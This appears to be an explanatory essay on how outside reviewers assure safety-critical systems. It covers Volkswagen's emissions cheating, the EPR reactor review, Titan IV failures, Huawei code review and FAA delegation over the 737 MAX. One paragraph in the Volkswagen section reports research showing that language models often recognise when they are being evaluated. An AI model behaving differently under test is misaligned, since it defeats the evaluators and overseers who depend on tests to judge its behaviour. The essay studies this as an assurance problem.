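Reviewers can also ask for a design in which no single part has to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate safeguards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly recommends pairing machine learning with a conventional safety system that can prevent accidents by itself and that engineers can verify rigorously. This suits a driverless crane in a factory, which can just stop, but a car in fast traffic often has no such simple way to avoid an accident. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can measure how well a safety monitor works apart from the particular car it monitors.

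### Cars that recognised the test

A long test does not help if the machine behaves differently while it is being tested. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that did this. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the engine software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, which a driver on rollers has no reason to turn, and from the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Moritz Contag and colleagues took the software apart for *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it also compared the distance covered over time with stored curves for official test cycles. While the car matched a curve, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road the software cut them back, and the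 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, was not looking for fraud when it commissioned the tests that found the gap between laboratory and road emissions. It wanted to show Europeans that diesels could be clean on the road, as it assumed American ones were. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them around California, and one of them to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither faulty equipment nor an impossible standard could explain the Volkswagens' results.

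After the team published its figures in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, when the regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The regulators missed the software for years partly because their checks repeated the manufacturer's test. The EPA tested some models itself, but in a laboratory and on the same schedule, so the software recognised those tests too. The agency owned portable equipment and had caught truck-engine makers using the same trick in the 1990s, but it then concentrated its road tests on trucks. Manufacturers had to declare any software that weakened the pollution controls, but nobody at the agency routinely read the code to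 check. By 2011, the European Commission's own scientists had reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and officials mostly attributed this to an undemanding test.

None of the statistics above would have helped, because the cars would have kept passing in any number of further laboratory tests. The fault was present on nearly every ordinary journey, and a few hours of driving exposed it. After the confession, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests they could not predict, and the European Union began to require measurements on the road.

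Some AI systems can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading language models records of tests and of ordinary use. The models could tell them apart much better than chance, though less well than people could. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, but nobody built these models to do so. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot rule out that it did.

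## Reviewing someone else's design: reactors, rockets and telecoms code

Regulators missed Volkswagen's software partly because nobody routinely read it. Reviewers who study the inside of a design can find faults that no test would trigger, but they know the design far less well than its designers do. British nuclear inspectors attempted such a review of the EPR, the reactor that the French companies EDF and Areva wanted to build in Britain. No practical test could confirm its target of one failure in a billion demands, so the inspectors had to judge the design mostly from documents.

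### How the inspectors worked

The review ran from 2008 to 2012 and centred on the companies' safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The inspectors first examined the companies' claims, such as how rarely the protection system would fail, then the arguments for those claims, and finally the detailed evidence. This order saved effort because inspectors could object to an overly ambitious claim before reading the records behind it.

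They judged the design against their Safety Assessment Principles, which apply to any nuclear plant and set goals without telling designers how to meet them. One principle is that the systems that protect a reactor in an emergency should be independent of those that run it day to day. An inspector can ask whether the two are connected without having designed a reactor, although checking the answer can take a lot of work.

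Nobody could have read everything, so the inspectors searched for likely weak points and spent most of their effort on the main protection system, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011). Finding no trouble where inspectors most expect it is more reassuring than finding none in a random sample, provided they guessed right about where it would be. For example, the inspectors suspected that a fault could spread between the protection system's four copies through the links they use to exchange data and vote on whether to shut the reactor down. They checked a sample of the design and were satisfied.

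The inspectors also hired a technical contractor to read much of the detail. The contractor worked under their supervision and wrote up its observations, but only the inspectors put formal questions to the companies or decided whether the design was good enough. Their mildest formal step was a technical query, and their most serious was a "regulatory issue", which could block approval. They raised only one regulatory issue about the control systems.

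### The letter of April 2009

The inspectors, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out that issue in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). They called the arrangement "overly complex". It relied on two computer platforms that the same company had originally developed. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, while Siemens's SPPA-T2000 ran many of the everyday controls and provided the backup protection.

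Nuclear engineers sort such systems into classes, and Class 1 systems have to meet the strictest standards. In the EPR, lower-class systems could send Class 1 systems signals that changed their behaviour, such as permission to start or block an action. A fault in an ordinary control computer might therefore interfere with the system meant to protect the plant from such faults. British practice was usually to let information flow only from the safety system to the others. The EPR's control room also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls.

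The companies claimed that the main protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000. The first claim was ten times stronger than British guidance allowed for software. The second was at the limit for a Class 1 system, but the backup was not Class 1, and as far as the inspectors knew nobody had developed it to the standards for nuclear protection systems. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both fail:

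1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion.

This is too optimistic if the two systems share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Suppose that one in every 100 failures of the main system has a cause that also disables the backup. The chance of losing both is then about

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million,

which is a hundred times worse than the claim. Making the backup ten times more reliable would hardly help, because separate failures of the two systems contribute only about 1% of the total. To support a figure of one in a billion, the companies would have needed to show that fewer than one in 10,000 failures of the main system would take the backup with it. Nobody had any way to observe that, and the shared origin and the many connections were reasons to doubt it.

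The one in 100 is an illustration, as the inspectors did not estimate the true proportion. They reported no bug in either system. Like Frances Kelsey with thalidomide, they could see that the applicant did not know what it claimed to know. The safety case also depended on the reliability figures, which were the hardest to defend. The inspectors had asked what would happen if those figures were more modest, and the companies' own study showed that the estimated risk from the whole plant would rise close to the regulator's limits or past them.

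The inspectors could compare the EPR with other reactors. At Sizewell B, an existing British plant, the operator had claimed one failure in 10,000 for the computerised protection system and one in 10 million when it was combined with a backup that used no computer. The EPR's designers were claiming a hundred times more reliability for two computers. The EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland already had a backup that did not depend on software, so the companies could hardly argue that one was impractical.

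### The redesign

The Finnish regulator had raised questions in December 2008, and the French regulator, ASN, followed in October 2009. That November the British, Finnish and French regulators declared in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle", and reported that the companies had agreed to change it. Their agreement is good evidence that the problem was real, but they didn't all discover it separately, because the British had sent copies of their letter to the French and the Finns.

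Areva replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. This was narrowly true. The regulators had said that the design broke a basic rule and that the companies had not shown it to be reliable enough, but they had not said that the reactor would fail. A year later Vincent de Rivaz, the head of EDF's British business, told Nuclear Engineering International that the matter had been "vital to resolve".

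The inspectors had already closed the issue in November 2010. The companies had agreed that network signals would travel only outwards from the main protection system, and that they would justify any exceptions case by case. They also added Class 1 displays and manual controls, raised the class of several control systems, and introduced a third protection system that uses no computers. They lowered their reliability claims to one failure in 10,000 for the main system and one in 100 for the computerised backup, and claimed one in 1,000 for the new system.

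These figures still multiply to one in a billion, but each system now has to meet a target that engineers might be able to support with evidence, and a software error common to both computers should not affect the third system. However, the inspectors noticed that the same electronics processed sensor readings for all three. If those electronics failed once in a million demands, the three systems would fail together at least that often, a thousand times more often than the multiplication suggests. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that the companies then proposed different types of sensor electronics and different modules for controlling pumps and valves.

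The inspectors still wanted tests of the main protection system, and asked for 50,000 simulated emergencies. Passing them all would give 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The companies at first committed to at least 5,000 tests on real hardware. By the rule of three, 5,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of only about one failure in 1,700 demands. The inspectors kept the requirement of 50,000 but left the tests for later, to be finished before the reactor raised power.

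The reviewers also had to leave a good deal of other work for later, because the detailed design of the British reactor did not exist yet. They instead studied samples of software from Flamanville, the EPR then under construction in France. When they said they were "broadly satisfied", they were judging a plan and the process for carrying it out. The first British EPRs, at Hinkley Point, are still under construction, so there is no service history of their protection systems to check that judgement against.

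### What the changes cost

EDF announced in January 2024 that it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. The Office for Nuclear Regulation replied with *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024), which counted 82 changes from the design review, 28 by the end of the main assessment and 54 while the companies settled the remaining issues. These changes cover the whole reactor, not just the control systems, and include lessons from the Fukushima accident. The regulator could not identify EDF's 7,000 changes in detail. It believes about 2,000 of them date from the detailed design stage, when EDF itself classed only 7% of changes as significant for safety, cost or schedule.

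Counting changes is a poor way to measure cost, though, because one change can lead to many others. The number of cabinets for the protection system rose from 18 to 36. More equipment gives off more heat and needs more cooling, and two of the buildings that house it gained a floor. The regulator estimates that this added less than 2% to the amount of concrete, but accepts that redesigning the buildings took considerable effort and that the changes in general were harder than the companies had expected.

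British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator points out that the companies never made this argument against any of the changes. That is some evidence that they thought the changes worthwhile, but a company that needs a regulator's approval may also prefer building another backup to spending a year arguing about it. The regulator was reviewing its own conduct, and it does not say how much the control-system changes cost. It does identify a benefit that has grown since the review, which is that a system without software is not exposed to hackers' attacks on software.

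France chose a different remedy. In August 2010 ASN ordered EDF to copy some protective functions at Flamanville from the lower-class computer platform to the higher-class one. Flamanville was further along, and the three regulators had said that different solutions could be equally safe. If they were right, Britain could have managed without the third system. But the French remedy still relies on software, so it offers less protection against an error that affects both platforms.

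### Rockets and the people who check them

Reactors fail too rarely for anyone to compare their record before and after a change in review. Rockets fail much more often, and in the 1990s the United States reduced the independent checking of its military launches. The Air Force buys its rockets from companies but has long paid the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does not build rockets, to examine them. Aerospace's engineers go through drawings, factory records and test results, redo some of the manufacturers' calculations, and tell the Air Force whether they think a rocket is ready. As defence budgets fell, the Air Force cut this work along with its own engineering staff, and relied more on the contractors to check their own work. A later defence panel (findings hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) concluded that cost had "replaced mission success as the primary driver"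 in managing space programmes.

Between August 1998 and April 1999, three missions in a row failed on the Titan IV, the Air Force's largest rocket. The first exploded soon after launch when damaged wiring cut power to its guidance system. On the second, the two parts of an upper stage did not separate properly because workers had wrapped insulating tape too tightly around a connector. On the third, somebody had typed −0.1992476 into the flight software instead of −1.992476, and the upper stage left a military communications satellite in a useless orbit. Independent checkers had examined that software, but they had used stand-in values instead of the actual flight values. Staff at the launch site noticed odd readings before launch, but nobody traced them to the misplaced decimal point.

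Keith Hall, who ran the American spy satellite agency, said in his *Statement of Mr. Keith R. Hall* that the president had ordered a report, due by November 1999, on the causes of the launch failures. The Air Force set up a Broad Area Review under Larry Welch, a retired general, with members from government and industry. The U.S. Air Force (1999) announced that engineering and workmanship faults had contributed to all three Titan failures. Welch's group also found that it was no longer clear who was responsible for a successful launch and that oversight had weakened, while attention was shifting to the rockets that would replace the Titan. The group called for stronger independent review.

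Boeing, which had made the upper stage that failed to separate, asked its own outside committee to investigate that failure and others, including those of two of its new Delta III rockets. Boeing (1999) reported that the committee blamed the company's design engineering processes and concluded that pressure over cost and schedule was not a factor. The committee's head, Sheila Widnall, had been Secretary of the Air Force from 1993 to 1997, when much of the cutting took place, so neither she nor Boeing was a neutral judge of that question. But the committee's account of how the separation failed is convincing. Designers and factory workers had misunderstood each other about how the hardware was supposed to work, and a reviewer could not have told from the drawings alone how tightly somebody had wrapped the tape.

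After the third failure, the Titan IV flew twelve more times before the Air Force retired it in 2005, and all twelve flights succeeded. This looks like a triumph for independent review. Before August 1998, however, the rocket had failed once in 24 flights. If the failure rate had simply gone back to that level, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be

(23/24)<sup>12</sup> ≈ 60%.

Four of the 27 flights up to April 1999 failed. Even at that much worse rate, twelve straight successes would happen about one time in seven. Also, the first of the twelve flew in May 1999, months before the review reported.

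The evidence that something had gone wrong is much stronger. At the earlier failure rate, any given three flights in a row would all fail about once in 14,000 times. But the earlier flights took place partly during the years of cuts, so the timing doesn't show that the cuts were to blame. After three expensive failures, the contractors also had good reason to be more careful, whatever the Air Force did about review. The details of the failures are better evidence than the flight record. At almost no cost, a second engineer would have caught the misplaced decimal point by comparing the number in the flight software with the intended one.

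### Reading Huawei's code

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and broadband networks. The British government worried that China might use this equipment to spy on or disrupt the networks. In 2010 it agreed with Huawei to open an evaluation centre in Banbury, which Huawei owned and paid for under a budget agreed every year. The centre's staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work. Its chief executive chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

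Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering in the centre's work, and they found small lapses. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, and the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff had expired for a time. The board decided that neither lapse had affected the work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

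The centre could read Huawei's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Before a network can run those instructions, a program called a compiler must translate them into binary code, a string of ones and zeros that people can barely read. Huawei shipped the binary code, so a reviewer who finds the source code harmless has learned nothing about the product unless the shipped binary was compiled from that source. Reviewers can check this by compiling the source again and comparing the result with the shipped binary, but this works only if the same source always produces the same binary.

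Huawei's software builds were often not repeatable. The oversight board, quoted in Converge Digest, complained that the build process had "no end-to-end integrity" and used some tools that could give different results each time. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the NCSC wanted every product in Britain to have repeatable builds. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched the code for eight product builds, but each match still required a special project. Huawei promised that matching would be possible for every official release to British operators from December 2020.

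Even matched code had to be reviewed again when the version changed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes four British operators using five versions of the same 5G base station, each of which the centre had to analyse separately. Huawei maintained that they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on other countries' analysis. In 2019 the centre completed 42 reviews of single products and four of larger network installations.

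In 2019 the centre discovered critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the weaknesses but introduced another major one in the process, and the NCSC told it to rewrite the code. The centre reported many more faults to operators that year than the year before. The NCSC attributed the increase to better searching and some badly written components, and did not think the products had become worse. Because the number of reported faults can rise through either better searching or worse products, it is a poor measure of a supplier.

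The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), it could offer "only limited assurance", and it repeated this in 2020. The way Huawei wrote software was the reason, more than any single fault. The centre understood the equipment already in British networks fairly well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair. But as long as Huawei kept making basic mistakes, each new version was likely to contain faults that nobody had found yet. In 2020 Huawei repaired everything the centre had reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

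Guo Ping, then Huawei's chairman, presented the board's findings that year as confirmation that the company's equipment had no "backdoors", or deliberately hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the faults it had seen were the work of the Chinese state. The centre could not have proved that there were no backdoors, because the code was full of ordinary mistakes and a programmer could have disguised a backdoor as one of them.

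The centre could not ban anything, and the ban that followed had little to do with its findings. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei would have to replace many of its components. The NCSC feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about some of the new products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July the government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government is now asking Parliament for wider powers of this kind over other industries, which ministers could use without naming the supplier.

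### What the outsiders needed

The Huawei centre had specialists whom the NCSC called world-class, and better access than the reactor inspectors, who were reviewing an unfinished design. Yet the inspectors got their redesign in nineteen months, while the centre was still reporting the same kinds of defects after ten years. This is partly because the inspectors could refuse approval. EDF and Areva could not build the reactor until they had satisfied them, whereas Huawei's equipment was already in the networks and the centre could only report on it. The inspectors' task was also much easier, because they needed changes to a design on paper, while the centre needed thousands of programmers to change how they worked.

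General principles were most useful for finding faults in the structure of a design. The reactor inspectors found a serious weakness by applying the rule about independence, without having to find a mistake in the code. A similar rule, that a supplier should be able to rebuild its own product, exposed the problems with Huawei's software. No such rule would have revealed that a number on the Titan was ten times too small. To find that error, a reviewer needs access to the actual values and has to know what they should be. That usually means hiring people who have done similar work, and they are scarce. The oversight board expected the centre to struggle to recruit them, and the reactor inspectors had to pay for outside help.

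A reviewer can also demand more than anyone could build. The inspectors could point to rival designs at Sizewell B and Olkiluoto to show that their demands were reasonable. The Huawei centre had no rival designs to compare because it examined only one company's products. Its reports therefore can't show whether Huawei's competitors wrote better code, which an operator choosing between suppliers needed to know.

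The value of these reviews depended partly on their timing. The Finnish, French and British regulators all saw the same weakness in the EPR. The British regulator could ask for a system with no software because construction had not started, but France was already building its reactor and its regulator settled for rearranging the software.

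## Letting the manufacturer's engineers check: aircraft certification

The British reactor inspectors hired a contractor to read what they had no time to read themselves. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gets far more help, most of it from the company whose aircraft it is judging. Under a practice called delegation, which Congress first authorised in the 1920s, some of the manufacturer's employees, known as designees, make findings on the FAA's behalf.

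### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

An airliner needs two kinds of approval. The FAA grants a type certificate for the design, and each aircraft the factory builds needs its own airworthiness certificate. A design can be flawed even if the factory follows it exactly, and the factory can make mistakes in building a good design.

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply. If it is modifying an older model, it can often leave the unchanged parts under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, therefore had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 onwards. The manufacturer then writes plans for showing that the design complies with each rule. Its engineers also list the ways each system could fail, grade the consequences from minor to catastrophic, and show that the more serious failures are less likely.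 At each step someone, often a designee, has to examine the evidence and decide whether the design complies.

### Who the designees are

Downer describes the typical designee as an engineer with 15 to 20 years' experience who holds a key technical post and works on the aircraft being assessed. The manufacturer pays the designees and usually nominates them, while the FAA selects, trains and supervises them. Officially, they do routine work. The FAA keeps the critical work, such as setting the standards, designing the tests and deciding at the end whether the aircraft has met the rules.

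In practice the FAA has delegated much more. In March 1980 it had about three designees for every certification employee. By 1992 it had eleven, because the number of designees had risen by 330% and the number of staff by only 31%. In some specialities the ratio was over thirty to one. In 1993 the GAO concluded that designees were doing 90% to 95% of all regulatory activities.

Delegating so much would be harmless if the 5% or 10% the FAA kept were the activities that mattered most. But the FAA was delegating the work it didn't understand. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had delegated practically all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its staff didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it. Branches that dealt with advanced computers delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of their test plans, and branches that dealt with aircraft structures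 delegated the least.

Later the FAA began to authorise whole units inside companies. In 2019 Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

### Judging the engineers

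Downer doesn't think more staff would solve the problem, and he uses the bird test for engines to explain why. The bird has to strike the engine where it is most vulnerable. On most modern engines that is the front edge of a fan blade, but on some it may be the root or the tip, and a heavier or faster bird can change which point is weakest. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots, roughly that of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics prefer 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier, because at 200 knots the blade is more likely to take the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this. The right speed depends on how a particular blade breaks, and specialists disagree about that too.

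Certifying an airliner raises a great many such questions, and nobody can settle them by reading the rules more carefully. Downer argues that answering them well takes tacit knowledge, and that the people who have it work for the manufacturer. The FAA therefore relies on their judgement and puts its own effort into deciding whose judgement to trust, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. FAA staff deal with designers for years and hear who is careful and who puts career first. A British defence regulator, interviewed in 1996, described finding groups in one organisation that "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others fit for safety-critical work. In 1998 the National Research Council advised the FAA to work on the quality of manufacturers' design teams and processes rather than try to find problems in specific designs.

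As Downer acknowledges, one drawback is that the trusted engineers also define safety. By common estimates, passengers could survive the impact in about 80% of US airline accidents, and fire or smoke kills many of those who die. Campaigners have asked for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats. Airlines dislike the cost, and the FAA finds it hard to argue for these measures when the industry defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash.

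The more obvious objection is that the manufacturer pays the people who check its work. Official reviews from 1980 to 2004 mostly dismissed this on the grounds that the manufacturer wants a safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The history of the DC-10 gives this argument some support. After a series of notorious accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, TWA ran full-page advertisements saying it owned none, and few airlines bought its successor. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing. Engineers also have personal reasons to be careful. One told Downer that everybody on a project knows their families will fly on the aircraft.

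In 2009, eight years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Downer found the argument from self-interest credible but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new model, and a delay costs it money at once, while a hidden flaw may cost nothing for years. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. And if self-interest were enough, nobody would need certification. The DC-10's makers had as much to lose as anyone, and the accidents still happened. But Downer thought these objections largely irrelevant, because almost everyone agreed that the FAA had few alternatives.

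### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS acted on readings from only one.

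The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

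Boeing first designed MCAS as a milder function for tight turns at high speed, and a version was already flying on a military tanker. Then flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing's engineers still regarded high speed as the critical case, so they did not revise the safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software done after Boeing added the low-speed settings.

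Boeing's existing analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilot would recognise the problem in one second and react within another three. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot intervened it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which the pilot should have been able to overcome. But the four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the reviewers found no studies that supported it. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's balance each time.

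The probabilities were doubtful too. Boeing graded a false activation as "hazardous", which meant that it had to be rarer than one in ten million. To reach that figure, Boeing counted a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of flight conditions when the system failed. The system itself then had to be only this reliable:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

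The reviewers noted that this approach was not standard in the industry. The discount is reasonable if the failure does no harm in other conditions, but both aircraft got into trouble minutes after takeoff.

### What the FAA knew

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, the speed trim system. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed with the approach, and the House committee found no evidence that the designee told the FAA.

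In March 2016, Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS and, within hours, asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in the flight tests told the Transportation Department's inspector general they had known about the change, while certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they had not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the FAA as "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The certification documents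 did not plainly state which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

The FAA also delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing employees at the start of the project, and handed over more as it went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers but later delegated those too, giving up its best chance to recognise how important MCAS was. Boeing employees ended up judging Boeing's own analysis of the function.

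The reviewers nevertheless concluded that, with adequate involvement by the FAA, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". They found that the problem in this case was the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and that it was too little involved to assess the system independently. They believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, so the reviewers were partly judging their own practice. But airliners had an excellent safety record over decades of heavy delegation, which suggests that delegation is not dangerous in itself.

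If the reviewers were right, Downer's argument is too strong. An engineer could ask what MCAS would do if its one sensor failed without ever having built a 737, just as the reactor inspectors could ask whether two systems were independent without having built a reactor. The FAA's engineers mainly lacked a clear description of MCAS. Hindsight makes the question look easier than it was, but MCAS also used the stabiliser in a new way, and the reviewers thought this alone would have prompted a formal inquiry if the engineers had known the details.

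The designers also lacked knowledge they needed from airline pilots and psychologists, such as how quickly a surprised crew responds to several alarms at once. The FAA couldn't provide it either, because the agency had very few specialists in how people work with machines.

### The designees who noticed

Boeing's designees raised the right questions before the MAX entered service. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In 2016 a designee raised concerns about pilots' ability to cope with repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the designee did not take them to the FAA. The committee documented four cases in which designees failed to represent the FAA's interests, though it added that not all of them broke the FAA's rules.

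Downer was therefore right that insiders know things that regulators don't, but in this case the knowledge stayed inside the company. Designees were supposed to try to resolve concerns within Boeing's unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly about some technical points, but then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

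The survey doesn't show that pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS, since a designee may simply have accepted a colleague's answer. The Democratic majority's staff, who wanted to change the law, wrote the committee's report. But its account of the designees draws on Boeing documents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make designees independent enough. Following the existing rules more strictly would therefore not have been enough to fix the problem.

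### Reforms to the approval of designs

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command, and requires the FAA to approve individual designees in units like Boeing's. The FAA must also check assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain safety findings. Such a rule would have required the FAA to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

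The FAA approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) stated that it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The agency had delegated this kind of work on MCAS.

The MAX 10, the largest model, won approval on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft to be certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which requires manufacturers to do more on safety assessments and human factors. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights, totalling more than 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a particular failure would show only that it happens less than about once in 700 hours, so the approval depends far more on how well people examined the design than on the test flights.

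The MAX 10 also has an improved system for handling false angle-of-attack readings. Boeing had already changed MCAS to compare both sensors, but the new system is meant to help with bad readings more generally. Airlines have until October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to add it to the MAXs they already fly.

Closer review may have added to the MAX 10's delays, though Boeing also had technical problems to solve. In 2020 Boeing expected to deliver the first one in 2023, and OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing now expects that delivery in 2027. The inspector general's recommendation to update the rule on modified aircraft is still listed as open. Boeing had used that rule to certify the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design.

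### Returning the power to approve each aircraft

In 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In 2022 it did the same for each new 787, because of Boeing's poor production quality. Checking that each aircraft matches its approved design does not protect against a flaw like MCAS, which was part of the MAX's approved design.

The FAA's inspection of finished aircraft did not catch every manufacturing mistake. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing had not put back the bolts that held it. The aircraft was a few months old, and the FAA itself had issued its certificate. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, so an inspector at the end of the production line would not have seen that they were missing.

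In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where someone might have noticed the missing bolts. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that findings about production quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and it returned the authority in full for both models from 20 July 2026.

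The alternating weeks were a sensible experiment, because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines. But the announcement gave no figures, and everybody at Boeing knew the company was being tested. The pressure on designees was also recent. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to sign off a MAX that the designee thought did not comply, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

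### When judging people is enough

A regulator that relies on insiders needs to hear what they find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designees notice 90% of the serious faults a company would rather not fix, and that FAA engineers, who see less, notice 40%. If the designees report everything they notice, the FAA hears of 90%. If pressure or procedure stops two out of three reports, it hears of only 30% from them and would do better to rely on its own staff. Using both, it would learn of 58%, provided that the two groups miss faults independently. An insider's advantage in knowledge can therefore disappear easily, and protecting designees who report bad news may do more for safety than choosing more capable ones.

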